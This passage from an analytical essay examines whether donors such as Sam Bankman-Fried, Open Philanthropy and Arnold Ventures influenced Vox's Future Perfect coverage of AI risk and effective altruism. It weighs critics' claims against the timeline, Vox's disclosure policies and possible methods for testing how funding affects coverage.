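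The same essay contains a rival explanation for the alarming headlines, that they attract readers. Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote in a since-deleted tweet that a piece on worst-case scenarios had so far drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion. According to a Microsoft executive, Roose's 2023 account of a disturbing conversation with the company's chatbot was among the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times. The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed also mentioned decades of science fiction and the strangeness of a technology that might act by itself. Editors therefore had plenty of reasons to want the experts whom donors may well have supplied.

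In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used this research to make a much larger claim. He argued in a post on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025) set out Sacks's reasoning in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a report for Fortune. Weiss-Blatt now put the donors' total at more than $1 billion. Sacks cited this figure alongside a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

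The poll cannot support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect opinion about AI, including how free the press is to criticize it. The billion dollars was for studying and reducing existential risk, and some of it paid for technical research, so it can't all be counted as publicity. Sacks, a venture capitalist who wants light regulation, also has an interest in this argument.

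Open Philanthropy answered that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and said political leaders of both parties shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, had a better reply. He told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had manufactured the distrust, it would probably resemble their own worries more closely. Adelstein added that rich people taking a risk seriously is no reason to dismiss it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's narrower request, because readers can reasonably want to know who funds an expert even when the expert's argument is sound.

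### How Vox came into it

Hardly anyone seems to have argued that the $200,000 grant itself affected what Vox wrote about AI. Soave and Defector discussed the grant, but their concerns were favour and dependence. Weiss-Blatt's Freethink essay doesn't treat Vox as an offender and even quotes Piper to explain how effective altruism overlaps with the rationalist movement.

The closest thing to a direct accusation appeared in Vox itself. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that donors "such as Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried" had funded academics, think tanks and "journalistic outlets such as Asterisk, Vox Future Perfect". She thought this was an effective way to carry the movement's ideas across "institutional barriers", which normally exist to restrain favours and biases, but that it would sooner or later harm rigour and fairness. Cremer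 was writing about effective altruist ideas in general and did not single out AI or any article. The public list of Future Perfect's major donors does not include Open Philanthropy, so her claim about Vox depends on Bankman-Fried's funding.

Critics have extended the general charge to Vox mostly by association. Nearly all of them name Bankman-Fried among the people who funded alarm about AI, and Future Perfect took his foundation's money while writing about AI risk. Vox also shared a parent company with The Verge, which has hosted several Tarbell fellows.

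Vox's standing reply is its policy on philanthropic funding. In its *Ethics and Guidelines* (July 2026), the company says that advertising, membership and grants never influence what its journalists produce, and that funders can never have an article removed. It promises to disclose any current grant or investment from a company it writes about. Future Perfect's statement, reproduced on a Vox author page, adds that its writers may cover organisations they have personally given to, and that it will disclose this where relevant.

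These rules address donors buying favourable treatment or interfering in articles, but not how Vox decides which subjects to seek grants for, where a donor's influence would be hardest to see. The disclosure rule covers only companies and current relationships, so on a strict reading Vox would not have to disclose a grant that had ended, or a donor's stake in an AI company it was writing about.

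## What the record shows about money and coverage

The four complaints about donors would show up differently in Vox's archive. If Bankman-Fried bought favour, Vox would have written more gently about him than about rich people who gave it nothing. If donors chose the subjects, coverage would have shifted towards their interests after the money came. If Vox depended on its donors, it would have dropped work when they left. If it ignored context, it would have quoted experts from donor-funded groups without mentioning the funding. If there was a selection effect, with the donor picking people who already agreed with it, coverage would look much the same before and after the grant.

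Future Perfect's dependence on donors is the easiest to check. The project planned for 2023 stopped when FTX collapsed, but Future Perfect survived, as it had after losing the Rockefeller grant. It seems to have depended on donors in general more than on any one of them.

### AI coverage before the grant

Future Perfect had written about AI risk for almost four years before Bankman-Fried's foundation gave it any money. Piper published *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* on 2 November 2018, less than three weeks after Future Perfect launched, and wrote that others shared his fear.

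Her longer article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), followed on 21 December and was built around nine questions. She argued that AI systems were already good at games, translation and making images, and could surpass people at much else. They learn from huge amounts of data and sometimes reach a goal in a way their designers never expected, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They might also help design their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Piper's introduction cited Stephen Hawking, Musk and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley for the belief that advanced AI, "if deployed carelessly, could end all life on earth".

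In November 2020 effective altruists added the article to the *EA Handbook* (2020), a set of introductory readings on the movement's ideas. Piper had also quoted Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. CHAI (2018) announced the quotations on its website under the headline "CHAI Influences Vox Article". Weiss-Blatt worries about research groups reaching readers in this way.

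A grant from August 2022 cannot have caused any of these articles. The section had also taken up pandemic preparedness, the Bankman-Fried brothers' other main cause, before they gave it money. It launched a series on the subject, *Pandemic-Proof*, in April 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect. If the foundation wanted journalists who already shared its concerns, Future Perfect was an obvious choice.

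That match arose even though, as Matthews wrote in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, his editor and most of the staff were not effective altruists. They all chose subjects by the movement's method of comparing causes.

The dates rule out only the Bankman-Fried grant as a cause of the coverage. Rockefeller funded the section from its first day, so there is no earlier coverage to compare with. McClave's money came in 2020, when the section needed to replace Rockefeller's money, and funding can also sustain coverage that would otherwise have ended.

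### Vox on Bankman-Fried before the collapse

The best test of whether Vox favoured Bankman-Fried is what it published while he was still rich. Earlier in 2022 Matthews had written a long article about how effective altruism was coping with its sudden billions. He later recalled that he had expected Bankman-Fried to commit billions to very good causes. But in August, the month of the award, he called crypto "mathematically complex garbage" and questioned the morality of using Super Bowl ads and Vogue spreads to sell it to ordinary people. This criticism suggests he was not trying to please a donor who had made his fortune from crypto.

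Vox seems to have given only the month of the award, so it is unclear whether Matthews knew about the grant when he wrote this or whether there was anything to disclose yet.

Adam Johnson, a media critic writing for The Real News Network in December 2025, accused Vox of running "sycophantic write-ups" of billionaires, and named Bankman-Fried, Bill Gates, MacKenzie Scott, Dustin Moskovitz and John Arnold. Gates, Scott and Moskovitz do not appear on the public list of Future Perfect's major donors. If Vox flattered all five, the grant is a poor explanation for its coverage of Bankman-Fried. But a newsroom that writes warmly about philanthropists may find it easier to get money from them, and Arnold did later fund a Vox series.

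### Piper's interview

Piper had talked to Bankman-Fried over Zoom earlier in 2022 for a profile. In *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*, published on 16 November, she wrote that she had messaged him on Twitter three days earlier, not expecting a reply. They exchanged messages for more than an hour. He swore about regulators and called himself "the fallen wreckage" of a great fundraiser. The Block, whose own funding from Bankman-Fried was still secret, reported the interview the same day and included his response that he had not meant the messages to be public.

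The interview hurt effective altruism as well as Bankman-Fried. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, a New Yorker essay, critics immediately took his offhand remarks about ethics as proof that the movement was a sham. Some effective altruists read the remarks more narrowly. Piper had been asking about moral limits on doing good, and Bankman-Fried may have meant only that he had exaggerated his respect for those limits.

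Effective altruists then argued about whether Bankman-Fried had picked a friendly interviewer. One called the exchange a publicity exercise with a hand-picked journalist. Another noticed that Piper had put thumbs-up reactions on his claim that a hacker had taken money from FTX after the bankruptcy filing, but thought she was probably being friendly to keep him talking. But others thought her casual tone had led him to believe he was chatting with a friend, and that she should have asked before publishing.

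Piper replied that they were not friends and that the only previous contact she could find between them was the earlier interview. When she had started to explain what "on the record" meant at that interview, he had been impatient because he already knew. After the messages, she emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about what he had told her, and he answered without objecting. She expected him to dislike the article, but not to be surprised that there was one. She admitted she had been less careful with him than she would be with most people, because billions of dollars were missing and she felt a duty to find out where they had gone. She said he might have assumed that someone involved in effective altruism would not hurt him, but that protecting the movement was not her job.

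The evidence mostly supports her. Bankman-Fried was hardly selective about whom he talked to. *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing…*, by the newsletter writer Molly White, lists a New York Times event, an appearance on Good Morning America and a 3am phone call with a YouTuber who then had 6,000 subscribers. He may well have hoped for sympathy from Piper, but what she published damaged him badly.

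Vox's tough coverage of Bankman-Fried is still weak evidence about donor influence. By 16 November he had no more money to give, and a newsroom holding his grant had good reason to show its distance from him. Vox might have covered a solvent donor differently.

### Criticism of the movement

The same caution applies to Matthews's essay of 12 December, though it criticised the movement, which still had rich donors. Matthews blamed a culture he called "deeply immature and myopic", not billionaire money, concern for the distant future or "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the salary.

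Matthews thought the movement gave too much practical influence to philosophers, whose profession rewards surprising conclusions. He also thought Bankman-Fried had kept so little distance from his charities that his fall hurt the reputations of groups that had no part in his crimes. And he saw Bankman-Fried as a utilitarian who accepted no limits. Bankman-Fried had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep playing a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 percent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. Matthews wanted the movement to become much more averse to risk and to copy the dull habits of older foundations.

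Several effective altruists thought he was too harsh or argued badly. *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, a post on the movement's forum, accepted the charge of immaturity but rejected the attack on philosophy, arguing that no philosophical view recommends what Bankman-Fried did. Commenters added that FTX was a crypto start-up, not an effective altruist organisation, and that the FTX Future Fund had let many outsiders choose grants. The last point is a good one. Bankman-Fried's closeness to his charities worsened the damage but did not cause the fraud.

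Matthews still defended big donors, arguing that without them most causes with no corporate backers would lose to the status quo. But he acknowledged that donors can redirect a movement, citing the scholar Megan Ming Francis. She argues that the Garland Fund, a philanthropy backed by a banking heir, pushed the civil rights group NAACP away from fighting lynching and towards school desegregation. That work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, but lynching had mattered more to Black activists at the time. Matthews thought the movement was better off with the money anyway. Critics now worry about this kind of agenda-setting in AI journalism.

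In 2023 Vox also published Cremer's essay, which criticized how Future Perfect was funded. A section controlled by the movement would probably not have run it.

Vox's ties to Open Philanthropy are harder to assess because they involve jobs, not grants. Matthews's essay called it "a much more normal organization" and recommended it as a model. Almost three years later, Roush (2025) reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was going to work there. He now handles grants on abundance and growth, according to his staff page at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name. In November 2025 Vox covered the name change in *Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving, pursues more funding* (2025), a favourable account that credited the organisation's grants with helping to save an estimated 100,000 lives. The following August, Roush (2026) reported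 in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* that Bryan Walsh, Vox's senior editorial director and a member of Future Perfect, had joined the organisation as a senior editor and writer.

Nothing suggests that either man wrote with a job in mind, and shared beliefs are enough to explain the moves. But a reporter can have reason to stay on good terms with a large funder even if it has never given the newsroom anything, and a list of the newsroom's donors would not show that reason.

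### Stakes in AI companies

Like McClave, Bankman-Fried both funded the section and had a stake in Anthropic. According to the EA Forum entry on the company, he led its second funding round, of $580 million. Piper had written about the first round in 2021, a year after McClave began giving to the section.

Vox's written policy does not cover its donors' investments, but at least some recent Future Perfect articles about Anthropic disclose one. A note in these articles gives both facts a reader needs to see the conflict: the BEMC Foundation helps fund the section, and the foundation's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

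Vox's parent company, Vox Media, has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which Piper disclosed near the top of *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, an article from autumn 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was negotiating the sale of its control over the business, reportedly for a stake worth at least $37 billion. Piper wrote that many experts thought this much too low, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had handpicked the board responsible for getting a fair price. After six years of reporting on OpenAI, she believed its founders had been sincere, and she did not accept Musk's accusation of a deliberate bait-and-switch.

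This hardly looks like favour to a business partner. The article does leave out a little context, because Piper described Zvi Mowshowitz only as an "AI analyst" and didn't mention his fear that AI could be catastrophic. That omission matters little in an article about share prices, though it would matter more in one about extinction.

### The growth series

In December 2025 Vox launched The Case for Growth, a series funded entirely by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former energy trader John Arnold. Arnold joined Meta's board in February 2024. He has said he thinks the company wanted someone who understood energy, because AI data centres need so much of it.

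Johnson charged that the series promotes AI and serves Meta. He cited a podcast episode on how AI could create "a world without work" and an article by Walsh arguing that AI might help scientists find new ideas. He also objected that Vox treated cheap clean energy as imminent without showing that it was. By Johnson's account, the series covers housing, energy and transport, all areas in which its funder has goals. Arnold Ventures' *Infrastructure* (2025), a brief from the month before the launch, sets out those goals, which include fewer barriers to energy projects and a bigger electric grid.

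His case is weaker on motive. He emphasized a Meta press release about clean energy that came out the day before the launch, which could easily be a coincidence. He did not compare the series with what Vox published about AI elsewhere. The Bankman-Fried grant was for a project on obstacles to innovation, so Vox was interested in the subject before Arnold paid for it.

That history suggests that Arnold found a newsroom that already wanted to do this work, and that his money mattered. Vox's 2023 project stopped when its donor failed, and the growth series went ahead with a donor who could pay. Arnold could affect what Vox covered without suggesting any articles. His grant supported some rather hopeful coverage of AI, which doesn't fit the view that philanthropy mainly pays for alarm about it.

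Johnson acknowledged that Vox names the funder at the end of every article, but he wanted it to explain Arnold's and Meta's interests too. The request is reasonable and would bring the series into line with the note on Anthropic. Few people who see "Arnold Ventures" under an article about the electric grid will know that Arnold is a director of Meta.

### What a fair test would need

Research on other newsrooms suggests that grants commonly influence coverage. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff about nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to dictate content, but their grants still encouraged longer articles outside the daily news, on themes the foundations cared about. Interviews cannot show how many articles would have been different without the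 money.

Counting articles could show whether coverage varies with an outlet's funding, but the recent counts of AI coverage were designed for other purposes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries by the type of AI risk they covered. It used a chi-square test to check whether differences between countries were larger than chance would produce, and found such differences for every type of risk except privacy and security. The study also compared American outlets by their politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) took a similar approach to news from richer and poorer countries. Neither sorted outlets by who funds them, and the variation between countries doesn't show what caused it.

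A fair test for Vox would start by counting Future Perfect articles on AI risk before and after each grant, but it would also have to account for news events, which change coverage everywhere. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any count that spans those weeks will show a jump unrelated to donors.

The usual remedy is to subtract the change at a similar outlet that had no such grant. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI risk rose from 10 to 25 percent of Future Perfect's articles and from 5 to 18 percent of the other outlet's. The estimated effect of the grant is then (25 − 10) − (18 − 5), or 2 percentage points instead of 15.

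A comparable outlet would be hard to find because few newsrooms have a section inspired by effective altruism. The rest of Vox is a poor substitute because its editors could leave AI stories to Future Perfect. Staff changes also complicate the comparison, since one new AI writer on a team of nine could change the figures more than any donor. Percentages can mislead too. The team doubled in late 2021, probably because of the BEMC money, so the section could have published twice as many articles on AI risk while their share stayed the same. Critics would reasonably count that increase as an effect of the grant.

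There is almost nothing to measure for the Bankman-Fried grant. Vox had spent only $14,000 of it, on an unrelated project, and the three months between the award and the collapse are too short for a useful comparison. The larger BEMC grants would be better to study, and Vox could make that much easier by publishing which articles and salaries each grant paid for.
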